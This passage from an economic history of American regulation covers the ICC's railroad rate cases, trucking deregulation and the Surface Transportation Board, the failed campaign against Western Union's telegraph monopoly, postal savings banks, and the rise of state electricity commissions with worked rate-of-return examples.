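The eastern railroads soon tested the new law by asking in 1910 to raise all freight rates by 10 percent. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer for the shippers who later joined the Supreme Court, conceded that the railroads needed money. He claimed that they could save $1 million a day with "scientific management", a system of timing and reorganising factory work. The journalist Phillip Longman calls the figure baseless, according to Wilson Quarterly's *Killing the Railroads*, but the commission refused the increase.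 The railroads asked again, this time for 5 percent, and the commission granted part of it in July 1914 and most of the rest that December, after war broke out in Europe.

These cases are the clearest evidence that the commission had real power, since it barred some of the country's largest companies from raising their prices, and they had to comply. Public opinion was also against the railroads. *The Rise of the Interstate Commerce Commission* (1915), a law journal article, warned that without legal limits the main railroads could cause a famine just by raising their rates.

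The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission had used this power to ruin the industry. Wages and the price of materials were rising, and the commission kept rates too low for railroads to cover them and still attract investors. In 1917 wartime traffic overwhelmed the railroads, and the government took them over. Martin thought the commission had been too close to the railroads' customers, whereas Huntington and Bernstein thought it had grown too close to the companies.

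Suppose a railroad takes in $100 million a year. It spends $70 million on wages, fuel and repairs and $20 million on interest, which leaves $10 million for shareholders. If wages and materials go up by a tenth, running costs rise to $77 million and shareholders are left with $3 million. A 7 percent rate increase would make up the difference. If the commission refuses it, few people will want to buy new shares, so the railroad has to borrow to pay for new track. If the new debt costs $2 million a year, shareholders get $1 million, and lenders begin to worry too.

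Longman's account fits this pattern. He writes that the average price of moving a ton of freight one mile fell by nearly 24 percent, which brought in more traffic, and that the railroads borrowed heavily to handle it. But he dates the steep fall in real rates from 1897, and the commission could not cap a rate until 1906, so the fall in the first nine years must have had other causes, mainly inflation. Martin's argument is stronger for the years after 1910, when railroads asked for increases and the commission turned them down.

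Low rates were also only part of the trouble in 1917. The worst breakdown was around New York harbour. The historian Keith Revell explains in *Cooperation, Capture, and Autonomy* (2000) that each railroad had spent vast sums on its own terminals there and would not share them. Higher rates might have paid for more terminals that no other railroad could use. Yet Revell also sees the law Congress passed in 1920 mainly as a response to the failure of prewar rate regulation, which supports Martin's main point.

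The railroads Martin describes were in much the same position as the power company in the quasi-rent example. A regulator that listened to shippers could hold down their income for years before the damage showed. The commission had kept to its purpose if that purpose was cheap freight, but most of the complaints in the 1880s were about unequal charges, and refusing every railroad the same percentage increase did nothing to make charges more equal.

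### The 1920 act

The Transportation Act of 1920 returned the railroads to their owners and gave the commission a new duty to provide the industry with a fair return. The commission could now stop a railroad from charging too little as well as too much, and railroads needed its permission to build or abandon a line.

Some railroads were much more profitable than others, so rates high enough to keep a weak railroad in business would make a strong one rich. Congress tried to deal with this by taking half of anything a railroad earned above 6 percent of its value. A railroad worth $100 million that earned $8 million was $2 million over that limit. It had to put $1 million in a reserve for its own bad years and pay the other $1 million into a fund for loans to other railroads. Congress repealed the scheme in 1933.

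Childs notes that by the 1910s most railroad executives wanted a stronger federal commission. State regulators were holding down local rates, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 1914 that the federal commission could override a state's rates when they interfered with interstate trade. The executives therefore had their own reasons to support the 1920 act. But the bargain view explains the act better than capture does, because the railroads accepted limits on their profits and gave up the freedom to build where they liked. In return, Congress offered investors a reason to come back after years of refused rate increases.

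Under the law, the commission was also supposed to merge the railroads into a few efficient systems while preserving competition between them, and these aims were hard to reconcile. The railroads merged largely as it suited them.

### The commission in the 1920s

Historians have often described the commission of the 1920s as passive, weakened by age and filled with conservatives appointed by Presidents Harding and Coolidge. Revell tested this view against a small group of railroad terminal cases.

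The 1920 act let the commission order one railroad to share its terminal with another if this was in the public interest. The Port Authority, which New York and New Jersey had created to reorganise their shared harbour, hoped the commission would use this power to make the railroads cooperate. It asked the commission to order the Pennsylvania Railroad to open its Hell Gate Bridge to competitors, and in 1928 the commissioners unanimously refused. The commission had called in 1917 for the port's terminals to be "made practically one", so the refusal looked like a surrender to the railroads.

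Revell compared it with earlier disputes in Hastings, Minnesota; York, Pennsylvania; and Port Arthur, Texas. In 1922 the commission favoured sharing in Hastings and refused to extend it in York and Port Arthur. When all three cases came back a few years later, it rejected sharing in Hastings and encouraged it in the other two. These reversals went in different directions, whereas they should all have gone the same way if the Republican appointees had been turning the commission towards the railroads.

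The votes did not follow party lines either. Clyde Aitchison, a Woodrow Wilson appointee, wrote the majority opinion against sharing at Hell Gate and the one for it in the second York case. Ernest Lewis, a Harding appointee, voted with him both times. Three of the four commissioners who still wanted sharing in the second Hastings case were Harding appointees. Joseph Eastman, who wanted the government to own the railroads, voted against sharing.

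The Hastings case helps to explain this. The law required the visiting railroad to pay for the terminal as though the government were seizing the property, and early estimates put the cost at between $10,247 and $19,632 a year. The railroad expected to move at most 694 cars a year through Hastings, so it would have paid roughly $15 to $28 a car, not counting the cost of moving them. Revell argues that the commission's precedents and procedural habits shielded it from outside pressure, and in these cases that seems right.

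Politicians did put pressure on the commission. President Harding contacted a commissioner about at least one matter. The Senate refused to confirm John Esch for another term because it disliked his votes on coal rates, although he had helped write the 1920 act as a congressman. Most of this pressure served regions that wanted cheaper freight than their rivals, rather than the railroad industry.

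But the commission depended on the railroads for evidence. At Hell Gate, everything it heard about how hard it would be to run extra trains over the bridge came from the railroads, because the Port Authority had no legal power to demand their records. Even honest commissioners could therefore see the bridge as the Pennsylvania Railroad described it. The terminal cases were also a small part of the commission's work, since one division alone decided 1,017 cases in the year to mid-1928. The terminal cases show that the railroads did not control the commissioners' votes, but they are much weaker evidence about the larger policies that Huntington criticised.

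### Trucks, barges and agreed prices

Congress later passed the policies that did most to protect existing companies. The 1935 law on trucking let the commission decide who could enter the business, which routes a company could serve and which goods it could carry. Farmers failed to stop the law but won an exemption for trucks carrying their produce. Congress extended the commission's authority to barges in 1940 and to freight forwarders, which combine small shipments into larger loads, in 1942.

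The commission now had to settle disputes between competing industries. If a railroad cut its rates, truckers and barge owners could object that it was trying to ruin them. In 1961 the Southern Railway bought large new grain cars and proposed to cut some grain rates by more than half. Its competitors, including a barge company, fought the cut at the commission and in court. Farmers in the 1880s had wanted a commission to make railroads charge less for carrying grain, but the commission did not give this cut final approval until 1965.

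Congress also allowed competing carriers to agree on prices. The 1887 act had banned pools, so the railroads formed associations that set common rates instead. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that these associations broke antitrust law, but they carried on, and in 1902 the commission reported that the ruling had "no practical effect". In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto and exempted rate agreements from antitrust law if the commission approved them.

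The legal scholar Randal Picker finds that the commission had wanted supervised agreements between railroads since at least 1899, when it reported that they should be allowed. This fits poorly with the theory that commissions come to favour the industry as they age, because the commission was then only twelve years old and had almost no power. Its members seem to have believed sincerely that competition between railroads led to price wars and unequal charges. Even so, this is the commission's clearest failure on the test of purpose, because the shippers of the 1880s had hated pools, and by 1948 railroads and truckers could legally agree on prices with its approval.

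### What the controls cost

Economists began to attack the system in earnest in the 1950s and 1960s. George Hilton called the commission a cartel that existed to prevent price cuts. Limits on what truckers could carry and where were one source of waste. Suppose a round trip costs $1,000. With a load in each direction, each customer pays about $500. If the licence does not allow a return load, the truck comes home empty and the first customer pays the whole $1,000.

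The farm exemption let economists measure regulation's effect on trucking rates. In the 1950s federal courts ruled that dressed poultry counted as farm produce, so truckers could carry it without commission control. Agriculture Department researchers found that rates for hauling it then fell by about a third. The trucks, roads and poultry had stayed much the same, so most of the drop probably came from removing the regulation.

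The largest estimate covers railroads as well as trucks. Clifford Winston and three other economists calculated in *The Economic Effects of Surface Freight Deregulation* (1990) that shippers and their customers were gaining about $20 billion a year, in 1988 prices, because Congress had removed most of the controls. Their figure depends on a model of what would have happened without deregulation, so it is less certain than the poultry comparison. Paul Dempsey, a transport law scholar who contributed to the symposium on the act, stresses instead that several hundred truckers and airlines went bankrupt after deregulation, and that the railroads merged until only four major lines were left.

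The commission had not made the railroads rich either. Reason's *Back on Track* (1992) lists decades of warning signs, including worn-out track and poor earnings, and says that politicians acted only after the bankruptcies in the Northeast. Licensed truckers and their union, the Teamsters, had more to lose from deregulation than the railroads did and fought hardest to keep the controls.

### How the commission gave up its power

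In 1976 Congress let the commission exempt types of railroad traffic from regulation. The commissioners did not use this power until President Jimmy Carter began appointing people who wanted to. In 1978 the commission allowed railroads to sign private contracts with customers. It also approved almost every application to enter trucking, including some from people whose cheques for the fee bounced. Stone and Landry show that the two deregulation laws of 1980, the Staggers Rail Act and the Motor Carrier Act, mostly wrote into law what the commission was already doing.

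Capture theory has trouble explaining why the commission began to deregulate, since neither the truckers nor the commission's own staff wanted it to. The commissioners often overruled their staff, and Congress and the president could change the commission's direction within four years by changing its members. This fits Stigler's advice to look at the political support behind an agency. Ronald Reagan, who had promised smaller government, then appointed a chairman who favoured regulation, apparently to repay the Teamsters for their support in the election, but his other appointees outvoted the chairman. When the commission freed most boxcar traffic from its control, an appeals court ordered it in 1984 to keep part of the authority it was trying to give up.

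Some of the old rules also caused new harm. The rule that carriers must charge the rates they filed with the commission had once protected small shippers from secret deals. In the 1980s, many truckers agreed on discounts with customers but never filed the lower rates, and many of those truckers later went bankrupt. Their creditors' representatives then sued the customers for the difference between the filed rate and what they had paid. The commission tried to stop them, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the filed rate was legally binding.

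The commission's staff fell from 2,113 in 1976 to 699 in 1989. A congressional watchdog found in 1994 that the commission was spending half its time on formalities. Merrill thinks much of its work had long been for show, with filings piling up unread. Members of Congress still liked having somewhere to send constituents' complaints. But Republicans who wanted to cut agencies won control of Congress in November 1994, and President Bill Clinton also wanted to close the commission. In December 1995 both houses voted to abolish it.

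### The Surface Transportation Board

The Surface Transportation Board opened on 2 January 1996 in the commission's building, with its telephone numbers and three of its commissioners. One of them told Stone that "Congress needed a trophy". Truck licensing went to the Federal Highway Administration, which was mainly concerned with safety, according to Econlib's *Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation*. In 2015 Congress made the board formally independent again and gave it five members, as many as the commission had in 1887.

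The board decides whether railroads may merge or abandon lines. The law also requires it to see that railroads can earn enough to keep investing and that customers get adequate service at reasonable rates (National Academies, *Modernizing Freight Rail Regulation*, 2015). The railroads' earnings are no longer much of a concern. Buck (2025) writes in the *Yale Law Journal* that their financial success has continued from the 2010s into the 2020s.

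American Heritage's *RIP ICC* says that the commission lasted decades longer than the railroad monopoly it was created to manage. That is true for shippers who can use trucks. But some coal, grain and chemical shippers send loads too heavy for trucks and have only one railroad, like the farmers in the Ohio town. The board can still limit their rates, but only if the railroad faces no effective competition and charges at least 180 percent of its variable cost, the part that depends on how much it carries. If the variable cost of moving a carload is $2,000, the board cannot limit a rate below $3,600. At or above that, the shipper still has to prove that the rate is unreasonable.

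## Why anger at the telegraph monopoly produced so little regulation

Western Union's critics had a clearer target than the railroads' critics did, because many railroads divided the country between them, while after 1866 a single telegraph company operated from coast to coast. Reformers attacked it in Congress for more than fifty years and never got a regulator strong enough to control it.

### Western Union's prices

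Western Union held more than 90 percent of the market after 1866, according to the economist Tomas Nonnenmacher. Between 1867 and 1900, the number of messages it carried each year rose from 5.8 million to 63.2 million, and the average price of a message fell from $1.09 to 30 cents. The company kept 30 to 40 percent of its revenue as profit.

The price may have fallen less than these figures suggest. Western Union's 1869 pamphlet *The Proposed Union of the Telegraph and Postal Systems* reported just over 10 million messages for the year to June 1867, at an average of 57 cents. Both sets of figures imply revenue of around $6 million, so they differ mainly in the number of messages. If the average was 57 cents in 1867, it fell by a little under half by 1900, while many other prices were falling too.

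### The Telegraph Act of 1866

The federal government had once owned a telegraph line. Congress paid $30,000 for Samuel Morse's first line, which opened between Washington and Baltimore in 1844. The line lost money, the Post Office was in deficit, and the government sold the line in 1847.

In 1866, the year Western Union absorbed its last two big rivals, members of Congress proposed helping new companies to compete, regulating prices or buying the company's lines. According to the historian Joshua Wolff's *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, a senator called such proposals an "entering wedge" against the monopoly. The act that passed that July was milder than most of these proposals. It let any telegraph company build across public land and along post roads, the routes that carried mail. In return, the company had to send government messages first, at a price the postmaster general fixed each year,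 and agree that the government could buy it out after five years. Five appraisers would set the purchase price, with two chosen by each side and the fifth chosen by those four.

*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) treats this as an option that expired in 1871. Western Union's president, William Orton, understood it as one that became available in 1871 and remained available, and Richard Kielbowicz reads it the same way in *Postal Enterprise* (2000).

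Congress wanted the act to bring in new competitors, according to the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Federal Regulation of the Media* (2024). But the best routes ran beside railroad tracks, and Western Union had contracts that gave it exclusive use of many of them. Western Union also accepted the act's terms, so it gained the same rights as the newcomers. When a Florida company with a monopoly under state law sued to keep Western Union out, the Supreme Court ruled for Western Union in 1877.

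The act did not limit what the public paid, so the only real check was the threat of a purchase. Congress would have had to vote for one without knowing the cost, and estimates of the lines' value varied widely. In the year to July 1869 Western Union made a net profit of $2.8 million, a little under 7 percent of its $40.6 million in stock, according to Scientific American's *Annual Report of the President of the Western Union Telegraph Company*. John Creswell, the postmaster general, later estimated that rebuilding every telegraph line in the country would cost $11.88 million. The same profit was almost 24 percent of that sum.

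Orton replied that the companies' property had a market value of at least $50 million. But investors paid that much because they expected the profits to continue, so the market price could not show that the profits were reasonable. Orton's objection to Creswell's estimate was stronger, because the one witness Creswell cited had put the cost at about $18 million even without import duty on the wire.

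### The campaign for a postal telegraph

Reformers introduced more than seventy bills for a government telegraph between 1866 and 1890, according to Hochfelder's *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (2002). Congressional committees reported in favour of a government role at least a dozen times between 1870 and 1896, but no bill became law.

Most postmasters general after 1870 supported the idea, and President Ulysses Grant recommended it to Congress in 1871. The Greenback Party, which wanted more paper money in circulation, put it in its 1884 platform. The Grange, the Farmers' Alliances and the People's Party campaigned for it too.

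These supporters objected to Western Union's large discounts for big commercial customers, its free telegrams for lawmakers and other influential people, and its prices for individuals, which were so high that personal messages made up less than 5 percent of its traffic. The farm groups also worried that whoever controlled the wires could restrict competition in any trade that depended on quick news of prices. Jay Gould, who took over Western Union in 1881, had a reputation for that sort of thing. Kielbowicz notes that the farm groups could therefore present a government monopoly of the telegraph as a way to protect competition everywhere else.

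The reformers could not agree on a plan. In 1871 and 1872 Congress considered one proposal for the Post Office to buy the whole telegraph system and another, from the Boston lawyer Gardiner Hubbard, for a specially chartered private company that would work with the Post Office. Postmaster General John Creswell backed the purchase and argued that the government should not favour one private company over the rest. Congress passed neither proposal. In 1873 Creswell gave up on a purchase and asked for a new government line to compete with Western Union, an idea he had opposed a year earlier.

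### Western Union's defence

In 1869 Western Union published a pamphlet replying to a bill from Representative Elihu Washburne of Illinois, who wanted the government to build a trial line. The company argued that private ownership already served Americans better. The United States had one telegraph office for every 7,549 people, while continental Europe had one for every 60,249. An average message cost 57 cents in the United States and about 82 cents in Europe.

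The price comparison was unfair because the European average included messages that crossed borders, which cost about three times as much as domestic ones, according to figures Orton quoted four years later. By then he was claiming only that American rates were about as low as Europe's. That was still respectable, because American messages usually travelled much further.

The pamphlet also reprinted newspaper editorials against the plan. The *Cincinnati Gazette* predicted fifty thousand new government jobs for politicians to hand out, and asked readers to imagine one party reading everyone's private telegrams during a presidential campaign. It added that nineteen people in twenty would never send a telegram but would pay taxes to support the service. Politicians did hand out post office jobs as rewards in 1869, so the fear about government jobs was realistic.

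Orton answered Creswell's attack in December 1873 with an open letter, Western Union's *A Letter to the Postmaster-General*. He admitted that "the chief object of the companies is to make profit for their stockholders", and said rates had halved in six years. He compared the $30,000 that Congress had spent on the telegraph with the nearly $65 million in bonds it had issued to help railroads, implying that the telegraph owed the public less in return.

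His main legal argument came from the 1866 act, which reformers had hoped would weaken the monopoly. He wrote that by accepting its terms, the companies had made a "compact" with the government, which could buy their lines at a fair valuation but could not compete with them. Tax-funded competition would be "simply monstrous", he argued, because the owners would be helping to pay for the destruction of their own property. A House committee had already accepted much of this argument and unanimously rejected three telegraph bills.

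Orton's history was less reliable. He wrote that the government had abandoned Morse's line on the advice of Cave Johnson, the postmaster general at the time. Johnson had admitted that the line did not pay, but he recommended keeping and extending it because he feared what the telegraph might become in private hands.

### Why none of the bills passed

Nonnenmacher credits Western Union's lobby with blocking almost all legislation. Stigler's theory would predict a strong lobby, since a company with nine-tenths of the market could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. But the railroads also lobbied hard, and they failed to stop the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887.

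Western Union had an ally that the railroads lacked, the Associated Press (AP). The two worked so closely that contemporaries called them "a double-headed monopoly", according to the historian Menahem Blondheim's *Rehearsal for Media Regulation* (2004). Western Union charged the AP's member newspapers less than a fifth of a cent a word, and the AP protected Western Union from criticism in the press, according to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*. Western Union also planted stories from London about the troubles of Britain's government telegraph.

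The *New York Tribune* said it opposed a government telegraph even though few customers would gain more from cheaper rates. But Western Union, in the pamphlet that reprinted the *Tribune*'s editorial, calculated that Washburne's bill would cost newspapers an extra million dollars a year. By that estimate, newspapers had a financial reason to oppose the bill, so Orton's claim that the press was almost unanimously on his side is weak evidence of what the public thought. Reformers did have some access to the press. *Scientific American* published an article in favour of a postal telegraph, though it doubted the bill before Congress.

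The most important difference from the railroads was probably who the customers were. Blondheim points out that only a small minority of Americans used Western Union, although nearly everyone who could read saw the news it carried. A grain farmer paid a railroad after every harvest and might never send a telegram. If the telegraph company overcharged a grain dealer, the farmer might get a slightly lower price for his wheat, but he would never see a bill. The heaviest users were businesses and newspapers, which had few votes, and the largest of them got discounts. In *Network Nation*, John dates wide public access to the telegraph only from 1910. The farm organisations supported the postal telegraph, but it competed with railroads, money and credit for their attention.

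Falling prices must have helped Western Union as well, although railroad rates were also falling when farmers were at their angriest. Farmers most resented paying more for a shorter haul. Telegraph customers had once faced the same problem. In the 1860s, Hubbard complained that a message to a distant city often cost less than one to a nearer place on the same line. Western Union blamed the mixture of price lists it had inherited from the companies it bought, and promised to revise them. By 1873, according to Orton, it charged by straight-line distance at the same rates in every region, except for a few cheaper routes in the Northeast. If so, the company had removed most of the kind of grievance that led to the railroad short-haul rule.

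The states could do little to regulate the telegraph because most telegrams crossed state lines. With railroads, angry farmers first won power in their own legislatures, and the 25 state commissions that existed by 1887 gave Congress something to copy. Telegraph reformers had to start in Washington, where farm voters were weaker.

Competition from the telephone is at most a partial explanation. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but as late as 1900 about 97 percent of calls were local, so it offered little competition for the long-distance messages that made up the telegraph's business. By then Congress had been rejecting telegraph bills for thirty years. Rival telegraph companies did more than the telephone to make the monopoly look less secure. The largest, the privately owned Postal Telegraph Company, had between 10 and 20 percent of the market at various times after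 the 1880s.

The campaign still had some effect. Hochfelder's *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2000) credits it with pushing Western Union to improve its service and encouraging the later movement for city-owned utilities. The company began its half-price night messages about 1870, while a House committee was considering a bill to buy all the lines. The timing suggests that fear of a purchase had some influence, but Orton said most of his price cuts were voluntary, and competition could also explain some of them.

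### Britain's government telegraph

Britain did what the American reformers wanted when its Post Office took over the country's private telegraph companies in 1870. The companies had charged up to two shillings for a message of more than 200 miles and three or four for one to Ireland. The Post Office charged one shilling for twenty words anywhere in the country. According to Western Union's own publications, the British sent 5.8 million messages in 1866 and 16.5 million in 1872, although some of that growth came before the takeover.

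The telegraph also lost money. An early estimate put the cost of buying the lines at £6.5 million, but by 1873 the official in charge expected the total investment to pass £10 million within two years. A parliamentary inquiry found that the telegraph had used more than £800,000 of the deposits in the Post Office's savings bank, and the postmaster general resigned. Most of these details come from Orton, who wanted the British telegraph to look bad, but Hochfelder also concludes that it soon ran a large deficit.

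Because of the deficit, British taxpayers covered part of the cost of each telegram, while American customers paid the full cost plus a good profit. Western Union's supporters could fairly point out that many of those taxpayers never sent a telegram. A more serious drawback, in Hochfelder's account, was that government ownership held back the telephone, presumably because the Post Office had an expensive telegraph to protect. Private ownership had a similar effect in the United States for a while. In 1879 Western Union and Bell signed a contract that divided the telegraph and telephone businesses between them.

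### The postal bank that Congress did create

In 1873, after a financial panic, Creswell also proposed that the Post Office take savings deposits guaranteed by the federal government. Members of Congress, mostly from the South and the states west of the Mississippi, introduced eighty bills for postal savings banks between then and 1910. Many supporters of a postal telegraph also supported these banks, which private bankers opposed as firmly as Western Union opposed the postal telegraph. Congress approved postal savings banks in 1910, even though the American Bankers Association had committed $1 million to stopping them.

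The banking panic of 1907 made the difference for postal savings. It ruined many banks, and both main parties endorsed postal savings in their 1908 platforms, the Democrats as a second choice after a government guarantee of bank deposits. Bankers disliked the guarantee even more, so they accepted the postal bank. No similar emergency hit the telegraph, whose customers might think they were paying too much but did not suddenly lose their savings.

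A savings bank was also a much smaller request, because the government did not have to buy a company and the post offices already existed. Congress then wrote the terms to protect private banks. Postal accounts paid 2 percent interest when private banks paid about 3.5 percent on average, nobody could hold more than $500, and the Post Office had to redeposit the money in local banks where it could. By 1915 nearly three-fifths of the depositors were immigrants, many of whom would have had little to do with an ordinary bank.

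The limits later stopped working as Congress had planned. When interest rates collapsed in the Depression, the 2 percent postal rate became attractive, and bankers complained that the Post Office was a serious competitor. By 1947 the postal savings system held about $3.4 billion for 4.2 million people. Then private rates rose while the postal rate could not, and by that time the federal government insured most private deposits too. In 1953 investigators found people leaving their cash at a post office while they went swimming. Congress closed the system in 1966 with the Post Office's agreement.

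Postal savings lasted for more than half a century and gave people a safe place for their money until they no longer needed one. But it had no authority over private banks, so it did not provide lasting oversight of banking. A government telegraph line like the one Creswell wanted in 1873 would have put much more pressure on a private company, so Congress was less willing to vote for it.

### From the 1910 law to the Communications Act

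Federal regulation of the telegraph finally came in a railroad bill, the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, which gave the ICC authority over interstate telegraph and telephone rates. The commission was busy with railroads and took up very few telegraph or telephone cases over the next 24 years.

By 1910 AT&T, which ran the Bell telephone system, had become the larger worry. It had gained control of Western Union in 1909 by buying 30 percent of its stock. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, wanted a single national system under private management. The purchase revived the campaign for government ownership. In 1912 the postmaster general again recommended a postal telegraph, but President William Howard Taft publicly disagreed, saying he preferred properly regulated private companies and did not want a much larger government workforce.

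President Woodrow Wilson wrote privately in April 1913 that "the government ought to own the telegraph lines of the country". His postmaster general, Albert Burleson, began working with Representative David Lewis on a bill to buy the telephone lines as well. AT&T responded with a huge file of arguments against public ownership for editors and politicians, including a report that telephone operators in Berlin had entertained their fiancés at the exchange.

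AT&T also offered concessions. In the Kingsbury Commitment of December 1913, it promised the Justice Department that it would sell Western Union, let independent telephone companies connect to its lines, and ask the ICC before buying any more of them. Nonnenmacher describes this as a voluntary promise, made to forestall stronger government action. AT&T had good reason to fear a lawsuit, because the government had just broken up Standard Oil under the antitrust laws.

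Historians often dismiss the commitment as a weak deal that let AT&T rebuild its monopoly. Janson and Yoo think it restrained the company more than these historians allow, and they put much of the blame for the monopoly's return on Burleson's later decisions. The deal did help AT&T politically in the short run, because Wilson backed away from government ownership. Lewis's bill died when Democrats who had supported the idea decided that ICC supervision was enough for the time being. Olney had told Perkins that a weak commission could protect the railroads in much the same way.

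Burleson got his chance during the First World War, when the Post Office took control of the country's telephone and telegraph systems on 1 August 1918. Congress had required it to pay the companies fair compensation, and wages were rising fast. Burleson raised telephone rates, faced strikes, and encouraged competing telephone companies to merge. The government returned the systems exactly a year after taking them.

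Federal control was a poor test of public ownership because it lasted only a year and took place during wartime inflation, and some members of Congress blamed Burleson rather than public ownership itself. It still ended the movement for a government telegraph. People had argued for half a century about what one might do, and opponents could now point to higher bills and strikes.

In 1934 the Communications Act created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over the ICC's authority over telephones and telegraphs along with the regulation of radio. It also inherited the postmaster general's power, under the 1866 act, to set the price of government telegrams. Some practices that had angered reformers continued. In 1935 Western Union had exclusive contracts with 1,316 hotels and 225 clubs, and companies were still giving away free telegrams, according to the Heinl Radio Business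 Letter (1935), a trade newsletter.

But by then Western Union was losing customers to AT&T, which had started its own typed-message service in 1931. TIME reported that Congress exempted the telegraph from antitrust law in 1943 so that Western Union could buy the Postal Telegraph Company if the FCC approved. The two companies merged that autumn. By 1945 AT&T's annual revenue was $1.9 billion, while domestic telegrams brought in $182 million. Hochfelder finds that regulators spent the following decades propping up Western Union as AT&T's only competitor, and that by the 1960s it was barely competing.

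## Electricity: the state commissions and the law against holding companies

Western Union spent half a century keeping regulators away, but the electric companies eventually asked for regulation. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran the largest electric company in Chicago, proposed that the states control prices in his own industry, and by the end of 1919 three-quarters of the states had agreed to do so. The electric industry's history is better evidence than the railroads' that companies get the regulation they want. But public anger also led to a 1935 law that broke up the industry's largest groups.

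### City franchises and city power plants

Early electric systems could not send power much more than a mile from the generator, so a large city had room for many small companies. Cities often gave franchises to several at once and relied on competition to keep prices down. When Insull arrived in 1892 to run Chicago Edison, it was one of thirty companies with power stations in the city, according to *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson, 2005).

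Local politicians could demand money for franchises. Illinois law limited franchises to twenty years, so Charles Yerkes, who had combined Chicago's small streetcar lines into one system, always had some about to expire. Politicians could extort money from him, and he could not sell long-term bonds. In 1897 he asked the state legislature to extend his franchises for fifty years and offered to accept a state regulatory commission in return. A journalist speculated in print that Yerkes had put aside half a million dollars for bribes, and the bill failed. The legislature instead let city councils grant franchises of up to fifty years.

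Chicago politicians then asked Insull what he would pay to keep out a new competitor. He refused to pay, so the council gave a fifty-year franchise to Commonwealth Electric, a company that existed only on paper. But Insull had quietly acquired the exclusive right to buy from every American maker of electrical equipment, so the new company could not have supplied any electricity. Within four months he bought it for $50,000, which gave him the only long electric franchise in the state, running until 1947.

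Other places owned their electric systems. Robert Bradley, in *The Origins of Political Electricity* (1996), counts four city-owned systems in 1882, 728 in 1900 and 1,534 in 1910. Most were in small towns, and even in 1922, near their peak, they served only 13 percent of the population.

Bradley, one of Kolko's free-market critics, doubts that customers were angry at all. The average price of a kilowatt-hour fell from 3.36 cents in 1902 to 2.48 cents in 1912, and he finds almost no organised consumer movement. He attributes the city-owned plants to local officials who wanted jobs, equipment makers who wanted sales, and towns that no private company was yet willing to serve. Each explanation must account for some of the plants, but voters kept choosing city ownership while private prices were falling, and electric companies worried more about city ownership than about competition.

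### Insull's offer

Insull had a sound technical reason to want to be a city's only power company. A power company needs enough generators for its busiest hour, and some of them stand idle the rest of the time. Suppose a city's lamps need 10,000 kilowatts in the evening and its factories need 8,000 during the day. Two companies serving them separately would need 18,000 kilowatts of generators, while a single company could serve both with little more than 10,000. In 1902 Insull sold power to an elevated railway very cheaply because the railway used generators that would otherwise have sat idle until people turned on their lights.

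Bradley replies that if one company could serve Chicago more cheaply, it would have won without the law's help. He thinks Insull feared newcomers with better machines, and some 45 firms still had the legal right to sell electricity in Chicago in 1907. Fear of competition was probably part of Insull's motive, but he had also struggled to borrow. After the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan for president in 1896 on a promise to ease farmers' debts by coining silver, Chicago Edison could no longer get bank loans, and Insull had to go to London to sell its bonds. Hausman and Neufeld (2003), in *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, also conclude that difficulty raising capital led the industry's leaders to embrace state regulation.

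In June 1898 Insull told the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, that competition "frightens the investor". He proposed that each territory have one company, with the state holding its prices to cost plus a reasonable profit. The public could buy the company out, but only at fair value, a condition much like the one Congress had attached to the Telegraph Act of 1866. Few of his colleagues liked the idea at first, but they accepted it in 1907, when the association's policy committee recommended state commissions as the way to avoid public ownership.

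The National Civic Federation, which brought together business leaders, union officials and academics, published a study the same year that also favoured regulated monopoly. Insull and the head of the mineworkers' union both sat on the Federation's executive committee. John Commons, an economist who had worked on the study, drafted Wisconsin's law. Massachusetts had regulated electric companies since 1887, but other states followed the Wisconsin and New York laws of 1907. By the end of 1919, commissions had authority over electric companies in 36 of the 48 states.

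The Wisconsin law gave Insull's side most of what he had proposed. It replaced existing franchises with open-ended ones that a city could end only by buying the company (Geddes, *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation*, 1992). A new company needed a certificate from the commission before it could compete. The commission also set prices and controlled the sale of new shares and bonds.

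Electric companies got protection from new competitors, but in 1887 the railroads had not got the legal pools they most wanted. Kolko's account therefore fits the electric commissions much better than the ICC. Still, the companies accepted price control mainly because they thought city ownership would be worse, and city voters had created that threat. Insull soon found the commissions useful. He noted that in 1917 they had approved about 90 percent of requests for higher rates, though wartime inflation made many of those requests reasonable. Two years later he complained that regulation in Illinois had reached a crisis.

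### How a commission sets the price of electricity

Commissions settled on a method called rate-of-return regulation. They work out how much money the company may collect in a year:

Allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (permitted rate of return × rate base)

Depreciation is the part of the cost of equipment that is charged each year as it wears out. The rate base is what the company has invested and not yet recovered through depreciation. Taxes are added on top.

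Suppose a company has spent $200 million on plants and wires and has recovered $50 million of it, so its rate base is $150 million. It spends $40 million a year on fuel, wages and repairs, and its equipment loses $8 million a year in value. The commission permits a return of 8 percent on the rate base, which is $12 million. The company may then collect a total of $60 million a year. If it sells 600 million kilowatt-hours, the average price is ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

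The commission settles these figures in a rate case, a hearing much like a trial. According to Joskow (2005), *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, the commission first decides the total, and may strike out costs it considers unreasonable, such as a fleet of corporate jets. It then decides how to divide the total among households, shops and factories. Customers' representatives can take part and challenge the company's figures.

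Joskow explains that regulated prices do not follow costs continuously, although many people believe they do. Prices stay fixed until the company, the commission or a complaint starts a new case, which may take years. If the company in the example cuts its operating costs by $2 million, it keeps the savings until then. If fuel becomes more expensive, it bears the loss. This delay gives managers a reason to avoid waste that they would not have if prices followed costs every month.

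The formula also gives the company a reason to overbuild. In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that when the permitted return is higher than the cost of raising money, a company gains by using more capital than it needs. Suppose the company in the example can raise money at 6 percent and needs a little more power. It could buy the power from a neighbour for $4 million a year, which customers would repay with no profit to the company, or build a small hydroelectric plant for $50 million that lasts 25 years and costs almost nothing to run. If it builds, customers pay $6 million in the first year instead of $4 million, with $2 million going to depreciation and $4 million to the return. The company needs only $3 million of that return to pay its investors, so shareholders gain $1 million a year at first, and the company builds the plant.

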